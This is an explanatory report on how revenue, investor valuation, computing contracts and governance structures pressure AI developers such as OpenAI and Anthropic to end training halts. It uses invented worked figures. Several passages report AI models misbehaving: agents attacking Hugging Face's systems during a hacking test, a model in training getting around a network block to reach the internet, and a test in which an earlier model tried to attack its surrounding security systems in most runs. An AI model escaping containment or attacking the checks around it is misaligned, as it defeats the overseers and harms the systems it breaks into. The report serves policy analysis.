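# Revenue and investor pressure on an AI developer to lift a training halt

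## What is a training halt, and who decides when it ends?

A training halt is a stop to some or all further training of an AI model. The developer may choose it, or a government may impose it. The leading developers sell access to models they have already trained and spend heavily on training better ones, so a halt leaves their current income in place for a time but delays the products meant to replace today's. In 2026 both OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, held back training of frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given time), citing safety. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), both were also expected to go public.

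Investors, lenders and suppliers of computing power keep their claims on an AI developer when it stops training. A halt may therefore end because the developer has dealt with the danger or because it has found waiting too expensive. To tell which, an outsider needs to know what stops in a halt, who can restart training, and on what evidence.

### How a company can stop training and keep selling

Training adjusts a language model's parameters, the very large set of numbers on which its behaviour depends. In pre-training, the initial stage, the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and the developer corrects the parameters where the predictions are poor. Reinforcement learning comes later, and SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* explains that models learn advanced skills at this stage through trial, error and feedback. The developer sets tasks,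 such as repairing a faulty program, scores each attempt, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent.

Deployment means running a copy of the trained model for the company's own staff or for customers, which can leave the model's parameters unchanged. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research in sealed-off computing environments from internal deployment to employees and external deployment to the public, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

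A company can stop adjusting a model's parameters and keep selling, because customers need only a finished copy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that work on customer-facing products continued during OpenAI's August pause. The company may sell the halted model, or it may halt work on a successor and sell what it already has. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an arrangement close to the second. The company had held back large reinforcement-learning runs for future versions of its Astra model while it prepared Astra for release, and at first only a group of testers could use the most advanced cybersecurity functions. Selling a model with such limits on customers, functions or safeguards is called restricted deployment. A developer can also finish a model and decline to release it, as OpenAI did in the autumn with GPT-6.1 Astra.

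One reason to halt training, and not just restrict what customers can do with a model, is that a model already takes actions while it is being trained. In reinforcement learning it may run code, use software tools and try to reach a network. Two incidents at OpenAI involved no customers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. On 20 September a model in training found a way around a network block and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家.

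### Who holds the key

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. A requirement can come from the company's own policy or from the state.

A developer that pauses training voluntarily can also decide when to resume. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic will begin pre-training its latest model in January instead of November 2026. Amodei said that no specific incident prompted the decision and that the delay would grow longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Anthropic set that condition and will judge whether it has been met. Amodei might resist the word "halt", since he wrote in his September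 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The delay still counts as a halt here because it stops training that would otherwise have taken place.

Other halts follow from a company's published safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of these policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to sell it, and the framework requires the company to "halt further development"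 until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Company leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. So the person who decides whether the halt continues also answers for the company's revenue, and the main check on that person is a board that has its own duties to the business. Changes to the framework go through the same process. The 2025 version anticipated an update before any model reached Critical. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, and two weeks later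 it classed Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

It can be hard to tell whether a pause is voluntary or required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown in Astra's development as required by the Preparedness Framework. The two-week stop in reinforcement learning that OpenAI disclosed later that month seems more like a choice, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) presents it as time taken to bring monitoring and security up to standard. The difference matters because a company can end a voluntary pause early without breaking any published rule, but to end a required one early it must breach its policy, rewrite it, or argue that the policy never applied.

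A developer cannot end a halt that a government imposes. Aviation has long worked this way. When authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing could not lift the order itself. AI has no settled equivalent. When OpenAI slowed Astra, a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

### What the law requires today

As of the end of November 2026, no enacted US law appears to require a developer to stop training because a model has reached a stated level of capability. California, New York and Illinois have all legislated on frontier AI, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that their laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's Senate Bill 53 is a year old, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats its implementation as unfinished. The law requires large developers to follow the safety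 frameworks they publish, so a halt clause in a framework may carry some indirect legal weight, although the developer writes the clause and can amend it.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but the Act names no capability at which training must stop. OpenAI covers its duties under the Act in a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*. It uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law's requirements.

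Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* counted three proposals from California and Congress in a single week of November that would allow emergency shutdowns, none of them enacted. A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Washington would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to suspend a model, but only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. According to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the draft would also bar every other agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. The House's FRONTIER Act would let the government halt deployment, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes the Anthropic draft, too, mainly as a power over release. Most of these proposals would therefore govern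 release more than training. Amodei's November essay goes further and calls for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Governments can already interrupt access to a model by other legal routes. Anthropic has said that US export restrictions cut off access to two of its models on 12 June 2026, and that access returned on 1 July after the government lifted the restrictions. The restrictions applied to the use of the models, not to training.

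### Trigger, scope and lifting condition

Whoever has authority over a halt must decide whether its trigger has occurred, which activities stop, and what the lifting condition is. The trigger is the stated finding that starts the halt, such as a dangerous capability or a failed safeguard. The lifting condition is what someone must show, and to whom, before training resumes.

A hypothetical case shows how much room for judgment each answer leaves. A developer sells Model A for $300 million a month and is training its successor, Model B. Its policy requires a halt if B can break into well-protected computer systems without human help. In tests, B breaks into 6 of 20 such systems when engineers give it specialist tools, and into 1 of 20 in the form customers would receive.

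| Decision | Strict version | Loose version |
|---|---|---|
| Has the trigger occurred? | Yes. The company counts the 6, because a determined attacker would supply the tools. | Not yet. The company counts the 1, calls the finding preliminary and orders more tests while training goes on. |
| What stops? | All training of B and its descendants, and all internal use of B with network access. | The largest reinforcement-learning run. Smaller runs continue, and pre-training of Model C begins. |
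| What lifts the halt? | Outside assessors repeat the attacks with new safeguards in place, against a pass mark that the company fixed in advance. | Company staff write a list of planned safeguards, and the chief executive finds it sufficient. |

A company that took the strict line throughout and one that stopped only the largest run could both announce that they had paused training to strengthen their safeguards. The loose version is not always dishonest. If customers can never obtain the specialist tools, the figure of 1 may be the better guide to the risk from selling B, and the strict version could cause months of delay over a false alarm.

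OpenAI's rules fall between these columns. The Preparedness Framework leans towards strictness on the trigger. Testers should use the model's most capable settings and a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, and treat any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Yet the final determination also rests on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which leaves room for argument in either direction. In August, OpenAI slowed work because of preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical, before it had settled the question.

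The phrase "further development" leaves the scope open. In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller-scale training and testing continued. OpenAI said the smaller runs would help it check its safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behaviour. That is a reasonable purpose, but "paused" described only part of the work.

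The lifting condition is the least exact of the three. Read literally, the halt clause lasts only until OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, which it could do in a document. Elsewhere the same framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, which a document alone can't do. When OpenAI announced the August pause, it wanted "more evidence of alignment" (evidence that a model behaves as its makers intend) before its largest run went ahead, but it gave no figure for how much would be enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, moves towards a firmer condition, with structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The company describes a full safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those in other safety-critical industries, as an aspiration, and concedes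 that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that by 30 November the company was proposing common industry thresholds, with developers showing adequate safeguards before they build anything more powerful. That would settle much of the lifting condition before a halt began, when the company has less money at stake.

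### What counts as commercial pressure

From here on, "commercial pressure" means a reason to lift a halt that comes from the company's income, financing or market position and would exist whether or not anyone had dealt with the danger. Suppose that, in the invented case, the assessors return after three months and find Model B still able to break into 6 of 20 systems. The company would still be losing customers to a rival's newer product and would still owe the next payment on a data-centre contract, so both are commercial pressures. The claim that new monitoring now stops every attack is a different sort of reason, because it holds only if something about the danger has changed.

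Companies themselves acknowledge the pressure. Amodei warned in a September essay that commercial incentives can lead to a race to the bottom on safety. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in November it cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. These statements are good evidence that pausing hurts a company, but no evidence that this harm shortened any particular pause.

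The definition concerns the reason for a decision and leaves open whether the decision was right. A company under severe financial strain may restart training on the same day its safeguards become adequate. Some non-commercial arguments for restarting also apply whether or not the danger has passed. One is Amodei's claim that democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first, although it tends to favour the same outcome as the commercial reasons.

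There are also good safety reasons to resume. Developers use reinforcement learning partly to correct bad behaviour, so stopping it can leave a worse model in use. OpenAI based a test on the Hugging Face incident, giving models very hard tasks and the opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, with its usual safeguards off, and the figures do not describe ordinary use. Still, if they are even roughly right, holding Astra back indefinitely would have kept customers on a model more inclined to break its limits. Research can also depend on continued work with capable models, and Amodei calls the current ones an almost endless gold mine of insight into how AI goes wrong. When OpenAI moved its paused workloads to more secure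 systems in August, it gave priority to safety and alignment work.

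## How does income from a halted model affect the wish to resume training?

The income that a developer keeps during a training halt makes it easier to wait, because it covers wages and computing bills while engineers repair whatever caused the halt. But it also makes waiting harder, because many customers bought the current model expecting a better one, and more of them may spend less or leave the longer the halt lasts. If the developer sells the halted model under restrictions, it also forgoes the income that wider sale would bring.

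### What the income pays for, and what it depends on

Anthropic's accounts, which it published in October 2026 ahead of its planned share sale, show how revenue affects a developer's ability to sustain a halt. In the first half of 2025, its computing and infrastructure costs were 201 per cent of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). Investors' money would have had to fund a halt at that time. A year later, the same costs took 55 per cent of $16.3 billion in revenue, and the operating loss for the half-year had shrunk to $693 million. In the third quarter, revenue reached $16.8 billion, and Anthropic told prospective investors that it had made an adjusted profit, which leaves out certain costs, as The Business Times' *Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue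 growth slowdown* reported. Anthropic could now probably stop training for some months and meet most of its running costs from sales. It could not save its whole training budget, because it has contracted for much of its computing capacity years ahead.

Yet the same income depends heavily on new models. Anthropic wrote in a draft of its prospectus that model releases drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of them to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Citing the published version, Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that models less than six months old generated more than 80 per cent of the company's revenue in the latest quarter.

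The 80 per cent figure overstates how much income a six-month halt would put at risk. When a new version appears, existing customers move to it, and their spending then counts as income from the new model even though many of them would have gone on paying for the old one. A halt threatens only the spending that came because the new model could do something the old one couldn't, and Anthropic's published figures don't separate the two kinds of spending. They also include a net revenue retention rate of about 900 per cent, meaning that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spends roughly $900. This suggests that existing customers can supply a lot of growth by themselves. But Anthropic released several new models during that year, so nobody can tell from the rate how much spending customers would have added with only the models of September 2025.

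Customers can also leave quickly. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, and the company expects this to continue (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*). Many of them have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*). Five unnamed customers supplied about a quarter of revenue, or roughly $8 billion, in the nine months to the end of September. A halt that worried only those five could hurt revenue more than one that mildly annoyed thousands of small customers.

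Falling prices add to the problem. Yeni Şafak, citing Morningstar data, reports that the price of AI text processing fell by 97 per cent between the end of 2024 and October 2026. Spread evenly, that is a fall of about 15 per cent a month, so a developer selling at the average price would need usage to grow by about 17 per cent a month to keep its income steady. The best models hold their price better than the average one, but a model doesn't stay among the best indefinitely. Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20 per cent in September. A developer can replace a model whose price is falling if it has a successor ready, but during a halt it has to accept the lower price or find more buyers for its existing models.

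### Two models on restricted sale

In April 2026 Anthropic began selling Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not offer to the general public. The model was very good at finding security flaws in software, a skill that attackers could use as readily as defenders. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, access went to launch partners including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The price was $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which at those prices would buy 800 billion output tokens.

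On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. Each new organisation had to meet the company's security requirements first. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools. Anthropic wrote that it was working towards a general release, but that this would require safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

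Anthropic has published Mythos Preview's price, the credits and the approximate number of customers, but apparently not the model's revenue. Multiplying customers by price would not give that figure, because outsiders don't know how much the partners used the model or how much of that use the credits covered. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* attributes part of the company's growth to Mythos without giving a number. Some of that contribution may have been indirect. While Mythos Preview stayed restricted, Anthropic launched Claude Security, a product that scans customers' code using models on general sale, and the publicity around Mythos probably helped it.

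Mythos Preview is evidence about restricted sales but much weaker evidence about halts, because a developer in a real halt would have had only that first model to sell. Anthropic limited who could buy Mythos Preview, but by June it was offering two successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at $10 and $50 per million tokens, less than half the earlier price. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page for a later version, lists prices starting at $8 and $40, about two-thirds below those of Mythos Preview, and still limits access to vetted security specialists and life scientists.

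GPT-6 Astra is closer to the case of interest, because OpenAI had held back parts of its development. OpenAI placed the model at the Critical level in cybersecurity on 1 September, after Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Two days later, it began releasing the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a rollout first to a limited set of organisations, then over the following days to all paying ChatGPT subscribers and to developers who build on OpenAI's models.

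OpenAI mainly restricted what Astra would do. Anyone on a paid plan could expect the model, but it would refuse advanced security tasks such as writing a working attack on a known flaw, according to Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. Testers with access to its full cyber abilities included the US government and companies that OpenAI declined to name (Fortune, 2026). Ordinary customers pay $10 per million tokens sent to the model, about the same as for Anthropic's top model. OpenAI also needed more computing capacity before it could offer Astra widely, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, which relays the Financial Times. A shortage of chips therefore explains some of the staged release, which need not be due to caution alone.

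OpenAI does not appear to have published Astra's income separately, so the only evidence is indirect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi links Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to how impressive Astra was and partly to customers' dislike of several Anthropic models. Astra was on sale for at most the last four weeks of that quarter, so it is unlikely to have caused much of the slowdown.

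It is also hard to say how much income OpenAI lost through the restrictions. The obvious loss is from security firms that wanted the withheld functions. But OpenAI also expected the safeguards to interrupt other customers, including some doing work unrelated to cybersecurity and some running the model on long tasks. If the monitoring system flags a task from a developer using Astra through their own software, the task stops. Customers who pay by use don't pay for work that the model doesn't finish.

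The delay before the release probably mattered more. An OpenAI representative told Fortune that Astra had been "delayed a certain number of weeks because everything was paused". By then OpenAI had paid for the largest training run in its history, on more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A pause at this stage is unusually hard on the company because it has spent the money but has not yet sold the model. Once the model is on sale, the company has a new product, and halting the training of its successor costs little at first.

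The income a developer forgoes by restricting a model's sales need not push it towards more training. To collect that income, the company needs to sell the model more widely, which requires better protection against misuse. Anthropic could in principle have grown for some time by expanding from 200 customers towards the hundreds of thousands it had in mind, without training anything more capable. This would help a halted developer, because some of the commercial pressure would be to loosen the sales restriction rather than to lift the halt.

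However, a halt limits how far a developer can raise sales by improving safeguards, because some safeguards come from training. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, and in its tests of attempts to get round the rules, Astra's refusal rate was 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A strict halt would stop that work too. OpenAI also uses similar monitoring to catch a model's unauthorised actions, both inside the company and in customers' use. If managers judge the monitoring good enough for customers because they want the extra sales, they have already accepted much of the case that it is good enough for training.

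### What a halt costs: an example with invented figures

The figures for the following firm are invented. It earns $5 billion a month, which is a realistic scale, since Anthropic averaged $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. If the firm goes on training, its revenue grows by 5 per cent a month. If it halts, revenue grows by 1 per cent a month, as existing customers find more uses for the present model. After paying the costs of serving customers, it keeps 60 per cent of what they pay. (Anthropic's computing bill of 55 per cent of revenue included training, so the cost of computing for customers alone must have been lower.)

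The margin that the firm loses by halting for *n* months is

**Lost margin = m × R × { [(1+g) + (1+g)² + … + (1+g)ⁿ] − [(1+h) + (1+h)² + … + (1+h)ⁿ] }**

where *R* is monthly revenue when the halt begins, *g* is monthly growth with training, *h* is monthly growth during a halt, and *m* is the share of revenue left after serving costs. Over six months the firm earns $35.7 billion if it trains and $31.1 billion if it halts. The difference is $4.6 billion in revenue, and 60 per cent of that is a lost margin of about $2.8 billion.

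The halt costs the firm a large sum, but the firm can bear it because it still sells its existing models. It keeps $18.6 billion after serving costs, 13 per cent less than the $21.4 billion it would have kept if it had trained.

The result depends mostly on the gap between *g* and *h*. With training growth held at 5 per cent a month, six months of halt cost the following:

| Monthly growth during the halt | Revenue over six months | Lost margin |
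|---|---|---|
| 4% | $34.5bn | $0.7bn |
| 3% | $33.3bn | $1.4bn |
| 1% | $31.1bn | $2.8bn |
| 0% | $30.0bn | $3.4bn |
| −5% | $25.2bn | $6.3bn |

If customers barely notice the halt, the invented firm loses less than a billion dollars. If they begin to leave and revenue shrinks by 5 per cent a month, it loses about nine times as much. Anthropic's five largest customers each bring in 5 per cent of its revenue on average. If the invented firm lost one customer of that size on the first day of its halt, that alone would cost it about $0.9 billion in margin over the six months.

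Anthropic recently grew 45 per cent in a quarter, or about 13 per cent a month, which is much faster than 5 per cent. Using 13 per cent in the formula for *g*, with a halted firm still growing at 1 per cent, raises the six-month loss to $9.6 billion. Even if the gap stays at four percentage points, with growth falling from 13 per cent to 9, the loss is $3.6 billion, because the same gap applies to a larger business each month. A fast-growing developer therefore has more to lose from a halt than a slow-growing one of equal size.

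The total cost of a halt grows faster than its length. For small growth rates, it is approximately m × R × (g − h) × n(n+1)/2, which increases roughly with the square of the time. With the original figures, a three-month halt costs about $0.75 billion, a six-month halt $2.8 billion, and a full year $11.7 billion. The first month costs $120 million and the sixth about $840 million. A board that readily agreed to a halt in March could find the financial argument for ending it seven times stronger by August, although the danger has not changed.

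The loss may also outlast the halt. At the end of six months, the firm that kept training earns $6.7 billion a month and the firm that halted earns $5.3 billion. If both then grow at 5 per cent, the second firm stays behind and loses a further $6.0 billion in margin over the next six months, twice what it lost during the halt. If customers were only waiting for the successor and rush to buy it, the firm may close the gap within weeks. The calculation probably depends most on whether a halt postpones growth or destroys it, and we can't determine that from the invented figures.

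The firm can offset this loss with whatever it saves by not training. It would break even over the six months if the halt saved about $460 million a month. A firm that had to pay for its chips anyway would save much less, but it could use them to serve customers. That would have had some value to OpenAI in September, when it was short of capacity for Astra. The formula also leaves out the halt's effect on the firm's share price and debts, which may worry its directors more than six months of lost margin.

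### How customers took the calls to slow down

The least certain quantity in the real industry is *h*, the growth that remains when customers learn that the next model will come late. Events in September 2026 partly tested it. Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September, and within hours Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea.

Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges from Anthropic and OpenAI unsettled a number of startups that buy from them. Startups that build products on a developer's models have reason to worry, since many of them plan around abilities they expect the next model to have. But worried customers may keep buying, so the report is weak evidence of lost sales.

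PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* reports calmer views. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, said most business customers "aren't even using the state-of-the-art models to begin with". She thought developers had a financial reason to ease off, because training costs billions and selling existing models brings in more money. Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship, argued that it makes economic sense to advance only as fast as the market can absorb. If they are right, *h* is close to *g* and a halt costs the developer little.

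The National's opinion article *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) supports the same view with survey data. In Stanford's 2026 AI Index, 88 per cent of the organisations surveyed used AI in at least one part of their business, but the use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of several steps) was below 10 per cent in almost every business function. Research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis found that generative AI accounted for 5.7 per cent of working hours by August 2025. According to the article, companies need time to connect models to their own data, reorganise work and train staff, and a slowdown would give them that time. Some of the data is old, though. The working-hours figure predates Astra by a year, and the article also relies on a trial in which programmers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025. That trial is a poor guide to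 what customers want from the models of late 2026.

A more serious weakness is that these arguments describe the typical business, which provides little of developers' revenue. PYMNTS itself cites an index from the company Ramp in which the top 1 per cent of businesses account for the vast majority of developers' revenue from business customers. The heaviest users also use many more of the models' abilities than the median employee, according to OpenAI research cited by The National. Mikhailov could easily be right about most customers while the few who provide most of the revenue want each new model as soon as it is ready. In August, models that anyone can download processed more than half of the text passing through Vercel, a platform for software developers, up from 13 per cent in April, yet Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending there, Yeni Şafak reported. Customers seem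 to send routine work to cheap models and pay well for the strongest.

Sales figures do not yet settle the matter. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 145 per cent to 45 per cent in the third quarter, but most of that quarter had passed before Amodei made his call. Palazzolo's *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting* reports that many large customers were renegotiating their annual contracts with model developers during the autumn. Falling prices alone could explain this, but a customer that doubts when the next model will arrive also has some reason to commit to less spending for the coming year.

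The slowdown proposed in September would also cover the whole industry, so a dissatisfied customer would gain little by changing supplier. When one developer halts alone, its customers can move to another with a newer model, so they would probably react less mildly than they did in September.

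## How do valuation, share sales and debt add to the pressure?

A halt can cost a developer's owners far more than the lost sales. Investors value a fast-growing company on the income they expect it to earn years from now, so a modest shortfall in this year's revenue can reduce its market value by a much larger amount.

### The example firm's value and its bills

The hypothetical firm in the previous section earned $5 billion a month when its halt began. After six months its run rate (a recent month's revenue scaled up to a year) is $63.7 billion, against $80.4 billion if it had kept training. Investors often value such a company at a multiple of its run rate, and 20 is a realistic multiple. Anthropic's last private funding round valued it at $965 billion, which AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) puts at 20.5 times the run rate the company had stated in May.

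Suppose the firm has also contracted to pay $3.5 billion a month for computing capacity beyond what it needs to serve customers. When the halt begins, its margin after serving costs is $3 billion a month, so it starts out $500 million a month short of covering that contract.

| | Firm keeps training | Firm halts |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate after six months | $80.4bn | $63.7bn |
| Value at 20 times run rate | $1,608bn | $1,274bn |
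| First month in which margin covers the computing bill | Month 4 | Month 16 |
| Total shortfall before that month | $0.6bn | $3.7bn |

The difference in value is about $334 billion, over a hundred times the $2.8 billion of margin that the firm loses during the six months. Managers who looked only at the firm's income would think the halt affordable, but shareholders might not.

The $334 billion is the difference between two possible outcomes, though, so the halted firm's shareholders have not necessarily lost money. The firm was worth $1,200 billion when the halt began, and if its multiple stays at 20 times run rate, its value rises by $74 billion during the halt. But investors pay that multiple because they expect fast growth, and a firm growing at 1 per cent a month would struggle to keep it. Shareholders lose money if the multiple falls below about 18.8. At a multiple of 15, the firm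 is worth $955 billion, $245 billion less than when the halt began.

Investors might also treat the halt as only a delay. After six months, the halted firm's revenue is what the other firm's was after a little over one month, so the halted firm is about 4.8 months behind. If it then grows as the other firm did, all its future profits arrive 4.8 months late. Investors who want a return of 10 per cent a year would value the firm less than 4 per cent lower for that delay, a fall of about $60 billion. The fall in value therefore depends largely on whether investors believe growth will return. Managers can encourage that belief by naming a restart date, but a date is a poor condition for lifting the halt because it has no connection with the danger.

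The computing bill adds a different kind of pressure because the firm must pay it in cash. The table assumes that the halt lasts until the margin covers the bill. If the firm instead restarts after six months and grows at 5 per cent again, its margin covers the bill from month 8, after a total shortfall of about $2.5 billion. A firm worth over a trillion dollars can usually raise that much, but it would be asking investors for money just when its growth had slowed. The dates also depend heavily on the size of the bill. At $4.5 billion a month, the firm that trains covers it from month 9 and the halted firm from month 41.

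### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) put Anthropic's computing commitments at $518 billion, based on a September draft of its prospectus. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that the amended prospectus of 2 November listed about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. New contracts may explain part of the difference, because Anthropic was signing and amending agreements through the summer.

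The totals also differ because sources count different things. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* added up the contracts named in Anthropic's October filing and got about $637 billion. thezvi rounds the commitments to $800 billion. Yeni Şafak counted only the $417 billion or more that Anthropic has agreed since late 2025 to pay regardless of business conditions, and reported that cancellable and planned contracts could nearly double that figure. The $417 billion matters most for a halted developer, because training less wouldn't reduce what it owes.

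Most of this money goes to a few suppliers. The Wall Street Journal, as thezvi quotes it, lists $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft, all payable "regardless of actual usage". The Amazon contract runs until April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic also agreed to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business and a direct competitor, up to $120.5 billion over terms that extend into 2029. Anthropic expects SpaceXAI to finish delivering the capacity in December 2026, after which that contract will cost about $3.1 billion a month.

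Anthropic's payments under these contracts rise quickly, to $69.8 billion in the 12 months after the end of September, or about $5.8 billion a month. That is slightly more than its average monthly revenue in the third quarter, and nearly four times its average monthly spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Some of the new payments may buy equipment that lasts for years, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but Anthropic evidently signed these contracts expecting much higher revenue than it has now. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million by ordinary accounting rules, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second.

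Anthropic warned in its prospectus that slower growth than expected could strain its cash and raise the risk of defaulting under its financing agreements, because customers mostly pay by use while many infrastructure costs are fixed, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company also disclosed in the filing that it had delayed pre-training, and warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Companies usually list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning about pauses is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic's managers were. It may make future halts a little easier, because anyone who bought shares in November will find it hard to claim that Anthropic concealed the possibility.

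Anthropic has ample cash for now. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice what it owes under these contracts in the following year, and its share sales in November raised roughly $105 billion more before fees. It could still pay its suppliers through a halt of a few months, but it might not be able to through a halt of several years, because more than $800 billion of the commitments fall due after the first 12 months.

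### What shareholders can do

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 range it had set eight days earlier, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. The sale raised $81.3 billion, making it the largest stock market debut on record, and a private placement with suppliers and partners brought the total to $107.3 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* valued the company at about $1.3 trillion at the close, or $1.8 trillion counting shares promised to staff and others. The lower figure is about 19 times third-quarter revenue scaled up to a year, close to the example firm's multiple.

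In most listed companies, shareholders who disliked a halt could try to vote out the directors who had ordered it, but Anthropic's public shareholders don't have enough votes to do so. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board and whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The seven co-founders together hold one special share that always carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Financial Express explained that they hold it through a company in which each has one vote. Public shareholders have at most 49.9 per cent of the vote, so they can't elect any director against the founders' wishes.

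Anthropic told investors that the arrangement could hinder an unwanted merger or an attempt to remove directors, and that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, citing CNBC. Outside investors had a stronger position before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes a seven-seat board on which holders of voting preferred shares elected one director.

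The trust's majority was not secure, though. In early October, loops wrote, the trust had filled only three of its four seats, which left the board with six members, and Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie. If the three directors the trust had elected had voted to prolong a halt and the other three to end it, he would have decided. thezvi reads the new structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The trust chose both directors on Anthropic's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, but outsiders cannot tell from the committee's existence whether it can keep training stopped.

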